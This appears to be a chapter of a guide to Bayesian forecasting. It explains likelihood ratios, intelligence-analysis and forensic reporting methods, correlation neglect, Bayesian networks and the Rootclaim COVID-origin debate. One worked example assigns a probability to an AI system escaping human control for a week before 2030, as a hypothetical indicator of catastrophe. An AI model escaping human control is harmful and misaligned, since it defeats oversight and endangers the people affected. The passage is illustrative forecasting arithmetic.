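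People can learn to look for a matching pair if they see what they missed. In the 1981 pot experiment, some students had to uncover a third figure after hearing the right answer, so they always saw one complete pair. The share who chose a matching pair rose from 26% on the first problem to 71% on the fourth. Hearing the right answer alone was not enough and could even do harm. All 41 students in the other group who chose badly on the third problem but happened to name the right island chose badly again on the fourth.

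Intelligence agencies have a formal method for the same purpose, called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the Central Intelligence Agency. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works across each row, marking whether that piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all of them equally well doesn't help to choose between them. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour.

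Working across the rows is good practice because it makes the analyst consider the same evidence under every hypothesis. But in a trial of 50 intelligence analysts, published in 2018 by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, analysts trained in the method gave slightly less accurate final probabilities than those who used no set method, although they were better at judging which information was useful. The trial was small, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

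The method's marks don't record how strong the evidence is. An analyst might mark a fact as consistent with two hypotheses when it has a 90% probability under one and 45% under the other, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Four independent facts like it would have a combined ratio of 16, yet the method would give them no weight. The marks also leave out the base rate. Writing down a rough probability for each piece of evidence under each hypothesis would avoid the first problem, although the analyst would still have to find reasonable numbers.

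### A company's prediction about AI

Suppose an AI company announces that human-level AI will arrive within five years, and a forecaster's prior for this is 20%. If the prediction is true, the company would very probably make it, say with 90% probability. A forecaster who considers only this probability may treat the announcement as strong evidence.

But the company might make the same announcement if human-level AI were much further away, either to attract investors and staff or because it is sincerely mistaken. Suppose the probability of the announcement is 75% if the prediction is false. The likelihood ratio is then 90/75, or 1.2, and the forecaster's probability should rise from 20% to only 23%. If the 75% were instead 15%, and the 90% stayed the same, the ratio would be 6 and the forecaster's probability should rise to 60%.

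With the original figures, silence would be more informative than the announcement. The company would stay silent 10% of the time if human-level AI were near and 25% of the time if it were not. Silence would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and lower the probability from 20% to 9%.

The forecaster can also look for evidence that the company's motives explain less well. Suppose the company turns away profitable customers to keep more computing power for its own research. This makes exaggeration less likely, but a company that was sincerely mistaken might do the same. If the probability of turning customers away is 30% when human-level AI is near and 20% when it isn't, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecaster should move from 20% to 27%. Suppose instead that outside testers find that the company's system can complete most of a year-long research project without help. If the probability of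 this result is 40% when human-level AI is near and 10% when it isn't, the ratio is 4 and the forecaster should move from 20% to 50%. If human-level AI is near, the test result is less probable than the announcement, but it is much stronger evidence.

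## Putting numbers on qualitative evidence

For most evidence a forecaster meets, nobody has measured how often it appears when the hypothesis is true or when it is false. If a government cancels a round of trade talks, for example, no table gives the two likelihoods, so someone has to estimate them. The American military and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried this in the 1960s, and many forensic laboratories now do it routinely. Their experience supports a six-step procedure.

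1. State the hypothesis, with a date and a test that would settle it, and list the main ways it could be false.
2. Describe the observation in one sentence, and use the same sentence for both likelihoods.
3. Estimate the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. Then estimate it separately, supposing that the hypothesis is false.
4. Look for past cases in which you can count how often the observation occurred.
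5. Give each likelihood a range, and work out the lowest and highest ratios the ranges allow.
6. Multiply the prior odds by the ratio and ask whether you believe the result. If you don't, find the number that is wrong.

The second step matters because extra detail makes any observation less probable. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, describes how six members of his team tried and failed to estimate the probability of 777 imaginary intelligence reports under several hypotheses. One of his examples is a report about a cake decorated with a flag and candied flowers at a diplomatic reception. If the report had specified candied edelweiss, it would have been less probable under every hypothesis but no more informative. Suppose the cake with flowers has a probability of 2% if war is coming and 1% if it isn't, and one such cake in ten has edelweiss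 in either case. The extra detail cuts the probabilities to 0.2% and 0.1% and leaves the ratio at 2.

Edwards's team stopped estimating the two likelihoods separately and estimated their ratio directly. Separate estimates can still work if the description of the evidence leaves out details that are equally likely under either hypothesis. They also make it harder to forget to ask how likely the evidence is under the alternative hypothesis, an error called pseudodiagnosticity.

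It is best to estimate the likelihoods before seeing the evidence. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) recommends that scientists write down the probability of each main finding under each hypothesis, at least to the nearest order of magnitude, before they examine anything. In one of its examples, a suspect may have kicked in a double-glazed window, and the examiner expects to find many fragments from both panes on his clothes if he did. The examiner finds two fragments, both matching the same pane. Reporting only that they match would be misleading, because so few fragments may be evidence that he didn't do it. When the results are already known, the guideline suggests asking a colleague who hasn't seen them to make the estimates.

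Counts are worth looking for because even experts' estimates can be far off. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which forensic handwriting examiners estimated how often particular features occur in people's writing, with an average error of 20 percentage points. If the true likelihoods are 60% and 20%, the ratio is 3. Errors of 20 points in opposite directions could turn them into 40% and 40%, a ratio of 1, or into 80% and zero, an infinite ratio.

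### An example with counts

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that a bill will pass a state legislature this year. Of 100 similar bills in past years, 20 passed, so the prior is 20%. The forecaster then learns that a member of the opposing party signed on as a sponsor by the end of March. The same was true of 12 of the 20 bills that passed and 16 of the 80 that failed.

The likelihoods are 60% and 20%, so the ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by 3 gives odds of 3/4, a probability of 43%. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 12 of the 28 bills with such a sponsor passed. The ratio is still useful because the forecaster may have reason to change the prior. If the governing party has just lost its majority and only 10% of bills now pass, the same ratio gives a probability of 25%, provided sponsors still sign on for the same reasons.

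The counts are small, so the ratio is uncertain. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives a 95% range from 1.7 to 5.3, which puts the probability that the bill will pass between 30% and 57%. That range accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the forecaster chose the wrong bills to count.

If none of the 80 failed bills had a sponsor from the other party, the zero count would make the ratio infinite, and the forecaster would have to be certain that the bill will pass. A simple remedy is to add one to each count and two to each total, which is what Bayes' rule gives if every frequency was equally likely at the start. The likelihoods become 13/22 and 1/82, and the ratio is 48. The evidence is still very strong, but the probability that the bill will pass is 92% rather than 100%.

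### An example with judgment alone

Suppose two governments are negotiating a trade agreement, and a forecaster gives it a 30% chance of being signed by the end of the year. One side then cancels a scheduled round of talks. The forecaster has no usable record of cancelled rounds.

The forecaster can imagine 100 negotiations like this one that end in a signed agreement and estimate in how many a side would cancel a round at this stage. The answer is perhaps 20, with a plausible range of 10 to 30. Under the alternative, the talks may be failing, with about a 50% probability of a cancellation, or healthy but slow, with about a 25% probability. If failure accounts for 60% of the alternative, the likelihood is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%, with a range of perhaps 30% to 50%.

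The likelihood ratio is 20/40, or 0.5, which lowers the probability of an agreement from 30% to 18%. A ratio of 10/50, at one end of the forecaster's ranges, lowers it to 8%, and a ratio of 30/30, at the other end, leaves it at 30%. The ranges therefore include the possibility that the cancellation is uninformative, but not that it makes an agreement more likely.

The last step is to check whether 18% is believable. Suppose the forecaster feels that 25% would be more reasonable. That implies a likelihood ratio of 0.78, and if the 40% is right, about 31 of the 100 successful negotiations would have included a cancellation at this stage. It is easier for the forecaster to judge whether that is plausible than whether 25% feels better than 18%.

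### Edwards's machine

Edwards thought that people could judge single pieces of evidence fairly well but were poor at combining them. In the early 1960s he proposed a system in which people would estimate the likelihood ratio of each report and a computer would multiply the ratios. He called it a probabilistic information processing system, or PIP, and the US Air Force paid for the research.

The main experiment was set in an imaginary 1975. Students spent about ten hours learning its history and politics from a 50-page account, then sat a difficult exam. The 34 who finished the experiment played duty officers in the basement of the Pentagon. They worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar, spies and satellites. One report contained an estimate, based on the output of parachute factories and boot shops, that Soviet paratroop units had grown by about 20% in eight months.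 At the start of each scenario, the odds were 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each of five kinds of war.

After each report, the PIP group estimated how much more likely the report would be if each war were coming than if peace continued. The other three groups had to combine the evidence themselves. One revised the odds of each war, one gave probabilities, and one named a fair price for insurance against the war. Edwards intended the insurance method to be the closest to existing practice. The table uses the lines Edwards fitted to the results.

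| What people estimated | Final odds in a scenario pointing to war | Final odds in a scenario pointing to peace |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios, combined by computer | 99 to 1 for war | 99 to 1 for peace |
| Odds | 4 to 1 for war | 12 to 1 for peace |
| Probabilities | 4.6 to 1 for war | 7.7 to 1 for peace |
| Price of insurance | 1.9 to 1 for war | 6.6 to 1 for peace |

The groups largely agreed about which way the evidence pointed, and PIP's final odds correlated at 0.86 or more with those of every other group. Edwards concluded that PIP was at least twice as efficient as its nearest rival. But he measured efficiency by how far the odds moved, and nobody knew the correct odds because he had invented the reports.

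Some of that movement may have been a mistake. Edwards had deliberately made the reports weak, and about 90% of the PIP group's ratios were within 10% of 1. Only 2% were stronger than 2 to 1 in either direction. Later card experiments showed that people tend to overrate evidence this weak, and multiplying the ratios compounds the error. Someone who overstates each of 60 ratios by 5%, always in the same direction, will end up with odds 19 times too high.

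A smaller experiment in the same report, by Lawrence Phillips, gives better support because he could calculate the correct answers. When people estimated likelihood ratios and a formula combined them, the resulting odds were roughly comparable with the correct ones, sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough. Odds that people estimated directly were far less accurate.

Edwards also tested whether people should see the running total while they estimate ratios. He brought back eleven of the students and showed six of them the current odds. Their final odds moved about two-thirds as far, on the log scale, as those of the five who couldn't see the total. Edwards suspected that the six were choosing ratios to produce the total they wanted. This is weak evidence, because there were so few people and no correct answer to compare their odds with, but a forecaster loses nothing by hiding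 the total.

### The CIA's trials

The CIA began studying similar methods in 1967. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick describes a test programme in which analysts gave a starting estimate of the odds and then judged only likelihood ratios. If a foreign army moved troops to a border and an analyst thought this was twice as likely before a war as otherwise, the analyst entered 2/1 and a machine updated the odds. Zlotnick, who took part as an analyst, saw a psychological advantage in judging only the evidence, because analysts then have no earlier conclusion to defend.

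The trials exposed problems that don't arise with urns. One is that evidence goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders publicly said that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. An analyst might have given this some weight in July, but governments change their minds, and the machine would have kept the July ratio in its total indefinitely. Zlotnick suggested that analysts either estimate in advance how fast a piece of evidence will lose its value or revise the old ratios from time to time.

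Another problem is evidence that may change the outcome. In the same year, President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would take a grave view of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Such a warning is more likely if missiles are on their way, so an analyst applying Bayes' rule mechanically would raise the probability of missiles. But Kennedy hoped the warning would stop them from being sent. The rule still holds, but the likelihoods are hard to estimate.

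Zlotnick's solution was to have analysts suppose that the odds were even before the evidence and ask what they would be now. The new odds then equal the likelihood ratio. If an analyst would have moved from 50% to 40%, the ratio is 40/60, or 2/3. Applying that ratio to the analyst's real prior of, say, 10% gives a probability of about 7%. Zlotnick admitted that this method has a drawback, because analysts are once again judging the hypothesis instead of the evidence.

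The best-documented trial began after several intelligence officers warned in August 1969 that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that six senior analysts put the probability of an attack in September at between 20% and 85%. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate. They also listed the events that had influenced them, agreed on a master list, and estimated how likely each event was if an attack was coming and if it wasn't. A formula turned those likelihoods into a second estimate.

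One event on the list might be that the Soviet army had called up no reservists that week. Suppose an analyst who started with a 25% probability of an attack thought this was 60% likely if an attack was coming and 95% likely if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.63, which lowers the probability of an attack to 17%.

The Soviet Union did not attack. For every analyst except Analyst B, who had started at 85%, the calculated probabilities had always been lower than the intuitive ones, and so closer to the truth. But all six analysts were forecasting the same event, so this was closer to one test of the method than to six. Any method that leaned towards "no attack" would also have done well. Zlotnick had pointed out that the status quo usually continues, so a fair trial needs many crises, including some that end in a surprise. Fisk did not claim that the method produces better forecasts.

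Fisk did find the method useful for recording how each analyst weighed the evidence. Before the trial, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards, anyone could see that Analyst B had treated Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Peking that month as irrelevant, while Analyst E had considered it a strong sign that there would be no war. The analysts also valued the meetings, which introduced them to arguments they hadn't considered. A later CIA project applied the method to the Middle East. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes the results as "less straightforward, less satisfying, and less impressive" than those of the two other studies.

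### Words tied to numbers

Forensic scientists use likelihood ratios more routinely than intelligence agencies do. The ENFSI guideline, which covers laboratories across Europe, requires a likelihood ratio whenever a scientist evaluates findings for a court. Published data are the best basis for the probabilities in the ratio, but a scientist may rely on documented experience, as long as each probability is a number between 0 and 1 and not a word like "rare". If nobody can formulate an alternative hypothesis, the scientist must say that the findings cannot be evaluated.

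The scientist may report the ratio as a number or in words from a scale, but the number comes first and determines the words. The last column of this table adds the effect on a prior of 10%.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the hypothesis over the alternative | Probability after a prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak | 18% to 53% |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | 53% to 92% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | 92% to 99.1% |
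| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | 99.1% to 99.9% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | 99.9% to 99.999% |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Over 99.999% |

The scale has to accommodate DNA evidence, so its labels are misleading for most other purposes. Evidence that raises a probability from 10% to 50% has a likelihood ratio of 9, which counts as weak. Almost everything a political forecaster sees would be weak by this standard. The categories are also so wide that "moderate" support could raise a 5% prior to anywhere from 34% to 84%.

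Readers may even take weak support as evidence for the other side, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments on this with undergraduates and people recruited online. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, mock jurors thought the defendant slightly more guilty than before when they read that the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4.5, but less guilty when they read the verbal equivalent, "weak or limited" support.

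Researchers can measure how evidence affects a juror by dividing the juror's odds after the evidence by the odds before it. Morrison and colleagues call the result the effective likelihood ratio. If an expert means to convey a likelihood ratio of 4.5 but the juror goes from 50% to 45%, the effective ratio is 0.82. In a later experiment that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, the words "weak or limited" again lowered jurors' odds, as did a cross just to the right of the middle of a line, but the number 5.5 did not.

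A juror could have a good reason to react this way. If prosecutors present their best evidence, a weak item suggests they have nothing better. But the jurors who saw a number could have drawn the same conclusion and didn't, so the wording probably explains at least part of the effect. The ENFSI guideline warns scientists about the misunderstanding and tells them to name the alternative. It also suggests saying that the findings are "slightly more probable" under one hypothesis than the other. This wording describes a likelihood ratio more accurately, but none of the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed had tested wording of that kind.

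Even when likelihood ratios are given as numbers, people don't always give larger ones more weight. In one experiment that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, people gave shoe-print evidence about the same weight whether its ratio was 100 or 1,000,000, perhaps because they didn't believe a shoe print could have a ratio as high as 1,000,000. They did distinguish the two ratios when the evidence was DNA. Across the studies, people usually gave more weight to larger ratios, but Morrison and colleagues suspect that many only notice whether a ratio is above or below some threshold between 100 and 450. They concluded that existing research doesn't show which format is best.

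### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Suppose a juror understands the expert's number perfectly. It is still the expert's number, and the juror may have reason to use a different one. Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made this objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). Bayes' rule tells jurors to multiply their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer argued that forensic scientists had quietly replaced this with a hybrid:

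juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

Bayesian theory does not justify this substitution. The expert's ratio depends on which explanations the expert considered, how much weight they gave each one, and which statistical model they used to turn the data into probabilities.

For example, suppose an expert finds glass on a suspect's coat that matches a broken window. The probability of finding a match is 70% if he broke the window. If he is innocent, it is 50% if he works around broken glass and 5% if he doesn't. An expert who thinks there is a 20% chance that an innocent suspect would have such a job calculates a 14% probability of a match if he is innocent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. A juror who has heard testimony about his work may put that chance at 60%, which raises the probability of an innocent match to 32% and lowers the ratio to 2.2. If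 the juror's prior probability that the suspect broke the window was 20%, the expert's ratio raises it to 56%, while the juror's own ratio raises it to 35%.

Lund and Iyer would let experts use likelihood ratios, but wanted them to show how far the ratio changes under different reasonable assumptions, starting with strict assumptions and gradually relaxing them.

Eleven forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers replied in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018). They agreed that the hybrid is indefensible, but called the objection a straw man because nobody had recommended it. In court, the expert explains how they reached the ratio, lawyers question it, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies it. Gittelson and colleagues also rejected the idea that an expert's ratio can miss a "true value", since a ratio describes what a particular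 person knows. They worried that the objection would encourage experts to go back to simply stating that two samples match, which depends on the same judgments but conceals them.

In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), Lund and Iyer answered that few texts explain what the recipient should do with an expert's ratio, and that those that do often imply or directly suggest a particular use. Meanwhile, laboratories have continued to report likelihood ratios. SWGDAM (2025), a working group of DNA specialists from American and Canadian laboratories, put guidelines for reporting them into effect in April 2025.

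The two sides agree about the theory but disagree about practice, where Lund and Iyer have the stronger case. Gittelson and colleagues say that exploring the assumptions is already normal, but the ENFSI guideline says only that scientists "should consider" it. The freedom to modify a ratio is also of little use to jurors who treat 100 and 1,000,000 alike. But the same objection applies to any expert opinion, and a likelihood ratio at least has parts that others can inspect. A forecaster who borrows one should ask for both likelihoods and the list of alternatives, then recalculate the ratio with their own weights.

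### Asking for the probability with and without an indicator

It is sometimes easier to estimate the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence than the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. In the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees, forecasters estimate the probability of an AI outcome if an earlier event, called an indicator, happens and again if it doesn't. These estimates are posterior probabilities, but they imply a likelihood ratio when combined with the forecaster's probability for the indicator.

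Write U for the outcome and C for the indicator. By conservation of expected evidence, the forecaster's current probability of U has to be the average of the two conditional answers, weighted by the chance of each case. Rearranging Bayes' rule then gives the ratio for seeing the indicator:

likelihood ratio of C = [P(U | C) / P(not-U | C)] / [P(U) / P(not-U)]

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that, before 2030, an AI system will escape human control for at least a week. The forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6% if this happens and 1.5% if it doesn't. The current probability of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1.5%, or 2.4%. The likelihood ratio of the incident is the odds of catastrophe if it happens divided by the current odds, which is (6/94) / (2.4/97.6), or 2.6. If no such incident happens before 2030, the ratio is 0.62.

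The likelihood ratio is the odds with the incident divided by the forecaster's odds today, which already reflect the 20% chance of the incident. Dividing by the odds without the incident instead gives 4.2, which is too high. The more the forecaster expects the incident, the less it can change their estimate. If its probability were 80%, with the same conditional answers, the ratio would be only 1.2.

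The forecaster's answers also imply both likelihoods, which are worth checking. If a catastrophe is coming by 2100, the probability of an incident of this kind before 2030 is 0.2 × 6% / 2.4%, or 50%. If no catastrophe is coming, it is 0.2 × 94% / 97.6%, or 19%. A forecaster who thinks 50% is too high should change one of the original answers. This check is important because conditional questions ask people to judge the hypothesis, and in Edwards's experiments people who did that updated much less than people who judged the evidence.

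### Likelihoods from language models

A language model can estimate likelihoods for hundreds of observations in minutes, but its estimates need the same checks. For example, GPT-4o and Claude produced infinite ratios in the 2026 study by assigning the evidence zero probability if the hypothesis was false.

A forecaster can limit the damage by replacing each zero with an estimate of how often such answers are wrong. Suppose that observations to which a model assigns a probability of zero happen about one time in 50. Each zero then becomes 2%, and if the other likelihood is 90%, the ratio is 45 instead of infinity. A prior of 10% then rises to 83% instead of 100%.

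The forecaster can find out how often the model is wrong by testing it on cases with known counts. For the bills in the earlier example, they would ask the model how often bills that passed had a sponsor from the opposing party by the end of March, and how often bills that failed did. The correct answers are 60% and 20%. If the model gives 70% and 5%, its ratio is 14 when it should be 3, and most of the error comes from the second number. A few dozen questions like this would show whether the model usually sets the second number too low, and roughly how much to correct it.

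## Combining pieces of evidence that depend on one another

Most forecasts use several pieces of evidence. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is correct if the pieces are independent given the hypothesis, and also independent given its alternative. In other words, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, seeing one piece must tell us nothing about whether we will see the other. If it still tells us something, the pieces are conditionally dependent, and the second ratio has to take the first piece into account:

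P(E₁, E₂ | H) / P(E₁, E₂ | not-H) = [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not-H)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not-H)]

This is called the chain rule. A third piece would need likelihoods that assume both of the first two, and so on.

Suppose two pieces of evidence each have a probability of 80% if the hypothesis is true and 40% if it is false. Each has a likelihood ratio of 2, and multiplying these ratios gives 4. But once the first piece has appeared, suppose the second has a probability of 90% if the hypothesis is true and 70% if it is false. Its ratio is then 1.29, so the chain rule multiplies 2 by 1.29 to give a joint ratio of about 2.6. From a prior of 20%, the posterior probability is 39% with this joint ratio, compared with 50% with a ratio of 4.

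Dependence can also make evidence stronger. If the first piece lowered the probability of the second under the alternative from 40% to 20%, and left it at 80% under the hypothesis, the joint ratio would be 8. This can happen when each piece has an innocent explanation but the two explanations are rarely both true.

We can sometimes safely multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence that are correlated. Two good thermometers nearly always agree, only because both respond to the temperature. Once we know the temperature, we can't use one thermometer's small error to predict the other's.

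### The Sally Clark trial

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had told the court that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring 1 in 8,543, an estimate of the chance of one cot death in an affluent, non-smoking family. The Royal Statistical Society objected in 2001 that squaring is valid only if cot deaths in the same family are independent. Brothers share genes and a home, so their deaths may well not be independent. If a first cot death made a second ten times as likely, the chance of two would be 1 in 7.3 million.

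To find the probability that Clark was innocent, the court would have had to compare even a correct figure with the rate of double murders of babies, which are also very rare. If they occurred in one such family in 73 million, two cot deaths would be as likely as two murders on Meadow's figure, and ten times as likely after the tenfold correction. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results from the second baby.

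### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect is treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested for it by asking people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an equally reliable estimate. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75.

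One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw the 12 and three reports from intermediaries, each of which had averaged the 12 with one of the other numbers. The reports were 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants knew how the intermediaries worked, so they could recover each original number by doubling the report and subtracting 12. Anyone who averaged the four numbers on the screen would get 9.88, because the 12 would count two and a half times. The median answer was 9.2 in the group that saw the reports and 8 in the other.

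Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's answers on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 means ignoring the overlap completely. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the original numbers. Tripling the payment for accuracy made almost no difference. The median fell to 0.09 when people were given a hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do, and it was zero in a simpler version of the task.

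In another version, the intermediaries multiplied the original numbers by 1.5, and nearly everyone corrected for that. People can evidently do this sort of arithmetic but don't notice that overlap calls for it. Forecasters can remind themselves to check for overlap by asking, before they multiply likelihood ratios, what each pair of pieces of evidence has in common.

The error also appears in less artificial settings. In a 2013 version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann gave people two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts of German economic growth, and people again neglected the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines their own judgement with an AI's and wrongly treats the two as independent. When the two judgements share information, the AI's answer adds less, and the person counts the shared part twice. For example, a doctor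 and an AI that have read the same scan may both have been misled by the same shadow.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram showing which variables depend on which. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The arrows must not form a loop. Each node has a table with the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Software can use these tables to calculate how any observation changes the probabilities of every other variable. In *BARD*, Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) trace the method to a 1988 book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

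Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that a company will go bankrupt within a year. The network has one node at the top, for whether the company is short of cash. Four arrows run down from it. One goes to bankruptcy, and the others go to three warning signs: paying suppliers late, freezing recruitment and selling the headquarters. Of companies like this one, 20% are short of cash. The remaining tables are:

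| Event | Probability if short of cash | Probability if not |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy within a year | 40% | 2.5% |
| Each warning sign | 70% | 10% |

Before any signs appear, the probability of bankruptcy is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%, or 10%.

The diagram has no arrows between the warning signs. If the forecaster knew whether the company was short of cash, seeing one sign wouldn't change the probability of another sign or of bankruptcy. This is called screening off. But the forecaster doesn't know, so seeing one sign raises the probability of a cash shortage, and therefore of the other signs.

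Now suppose all three signs appear. The probability that a company is short of cash and shows all three is 0.2 × 0.7³ = 0.0686. The probability that it is not short of cash and shows all three is 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.0008. The probability that the company is short of cash is therefore 0.0686/0.0694, or about 99%, and the probability of bankruptcy is just under 40%.

A forecaster without the network might multiply the signs' likelihood ratios together. Each sign appears in 58% of companies that go bankrupt and 18% of those that don't, so its likelihood ratio is 3.2. The product for three signs is 33, which raises the probability of bankruptcy from 10% to 79%.

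| Warning signs seen so far | Probability of a cash shortage | Probability of bankruptcy | Probability of bankruptcy from simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| One | 64% | 26% | 26% |
| Two | 92% | 37% | 54% |
| Three | 99% | 40% | 79% |

The first sign has a likelihood ratio of 3.2, the second 1.7 and the third only 1.1. More signs of this kind could never raise the probability of failure above 40%, because 60% of companies that are short of cash survive the year. To justify a higher probability, the forecaster would need a different kind of evidence, such as whether the company's bank will lend it more.

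Networks also account for explaining away, in which finding one cause of an observation makes another cause less likely. Nicholson and colleagues use the example of Sam, a swimmer accused of taking performance-enhancing drugs. About 1% of swimmers take them. The test misses 5% of users and gives a false positive for 2% of non-users, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 47.5. One positive result raises the probability that Sam is a user to 32%, and a second raises it to 96%. Her doctor then confirms that she takes a rare medicine that can trigger a positive result, and the probability falls to 49%.

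The medicine offers another explanation for both results, though it isn't evidence about Sam's honesty. If it affects the two tests equally, it cuts the likelihood ratio of each from 47.5 to about 10. Simply multiplying the ratios was nearly right before the doctor spoke, because so few athletes take the medicine, but it was badly wrong afterwards.

### Whether networks help groups

BARD is an online system that helps people with no experience of Bayesian networks build one together. Each analyst first builds a network alone, then sees the others' anonymous versions and revises their own. The software does the calculations and drafts parts of a written report.

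Nicholson and colleagues report that BARD improved reasoning and problem-solving in early experiments. In a trial that its developers published in 2020, teams using BARD did much better on three probability problems than people working alone with ordinary office software. The result is encouraging, but the BARD users differed in having training and teammates as well as a network, so the trial doesn't show how much the network contributed.

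Problems with known answers also suit the method. The swimmer problem gives the rate of drug use and the test's error rates, so the main difficulty is combining them, which a network does without mistakes. In most forecasts, someone has to estimate those numbers, and the software will calculate just as precisely from bad estimates. Trials on real events with unknown likelihoods would be a better guide for forecasters.

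### The Rootclaim debate

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is a harder test, because analysts had to choose both the evidence and the numbers. Rootclaim, a project of the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, publishes Bayesian analyses of controversial questions and offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Rootclaim concluded that the virus had probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer who thought it had spread from animals, took the bet. *Practically-A-Book Review*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the 15-hour debate that followed. The two judges, one trained in microbiology and one in applied mathematics, both ruled for Miller.

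Miller thought a fair judge had an 80% chance of siding with him, so he put his chance of losing both judges at 20% squared, or 4%, if their votes were uncorrelated. But both judges would hear the same arguments, and if those arguments went badly, he would probably lose both. The true chance could have been as high as 20%.

Six people worked out odds from the evidence. A comment in a follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, lists them as powers of ten, which come to roughly these odds:

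| Analyst | Odds |
|---|---|
| Saar Wilf | 500 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Scott Alexander | 16 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Daniel Filan, who watched the debate | 25 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Will van Treuren, judge | 320 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Eric Stansifer, judge | 1,300 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Peter Miller | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for an animal origin |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by 23 orders of magnitude, but Miller's figure was not serious. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 to illustrate what the evidence would imply without any allowance for human error, and Miller responded with an extreme figure of his own. Without Miller's figure, the range is still about six orders of magnitude. Even the estimates of the four people with no stake in the bet, who all favoured an animal origin, differ by a factor of about 80.

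Some of the extreme numbers came from ignoring dependence. Miller's calculation multiplied about twenty stages. Alexander's example concerns the furin cleavage site, a part of the virus that helps it infect human airways. Perhaps there was a 1 in 10 chance that laboratory scientists would choose such an odd version of the site, and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add an extra building block in front of it. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200. But scientists deliberately testing unusual sites might do both. If half of those who made the first choice would also make the second, the probability of both is 1 in 20.

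Rootclaim's analysis of whether Vladimir Putin has cancer may have a similar problem. It halved the odds because he had kept his hair, and multiplied them by six because his face looked swollen. If cancer treatment can cause both hair loss and swelling, a patient who has kept his hair is less likely to be receiving that treatment. The swelling should then be weaker evidence of cancer than it would be on its own.

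Analysts also made different allowances for mistakes. Miller estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a lab leak would first show up at the Wuhan market where many early patients worked, because about one in 10,000 residents worked there. Wilf said he could have argued for a one in a million chance that the furin site evolved naturally, but used 1 in 20 in case his reasoning was wrong. He complained that the judges had compared his cautious number with Miller's unadjusted one.

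Wilf had a point. Even a small chance of an overlooked explanation can make a probability as low as 1 in 10,000 far too low, as with Turing's cipher. Allowing for this on every item of evidence may still not be enough, because the errors can depend on one another. For example, an analyst who misunderstands how viruses evolve may get several likelihoods wrong in the same direction.

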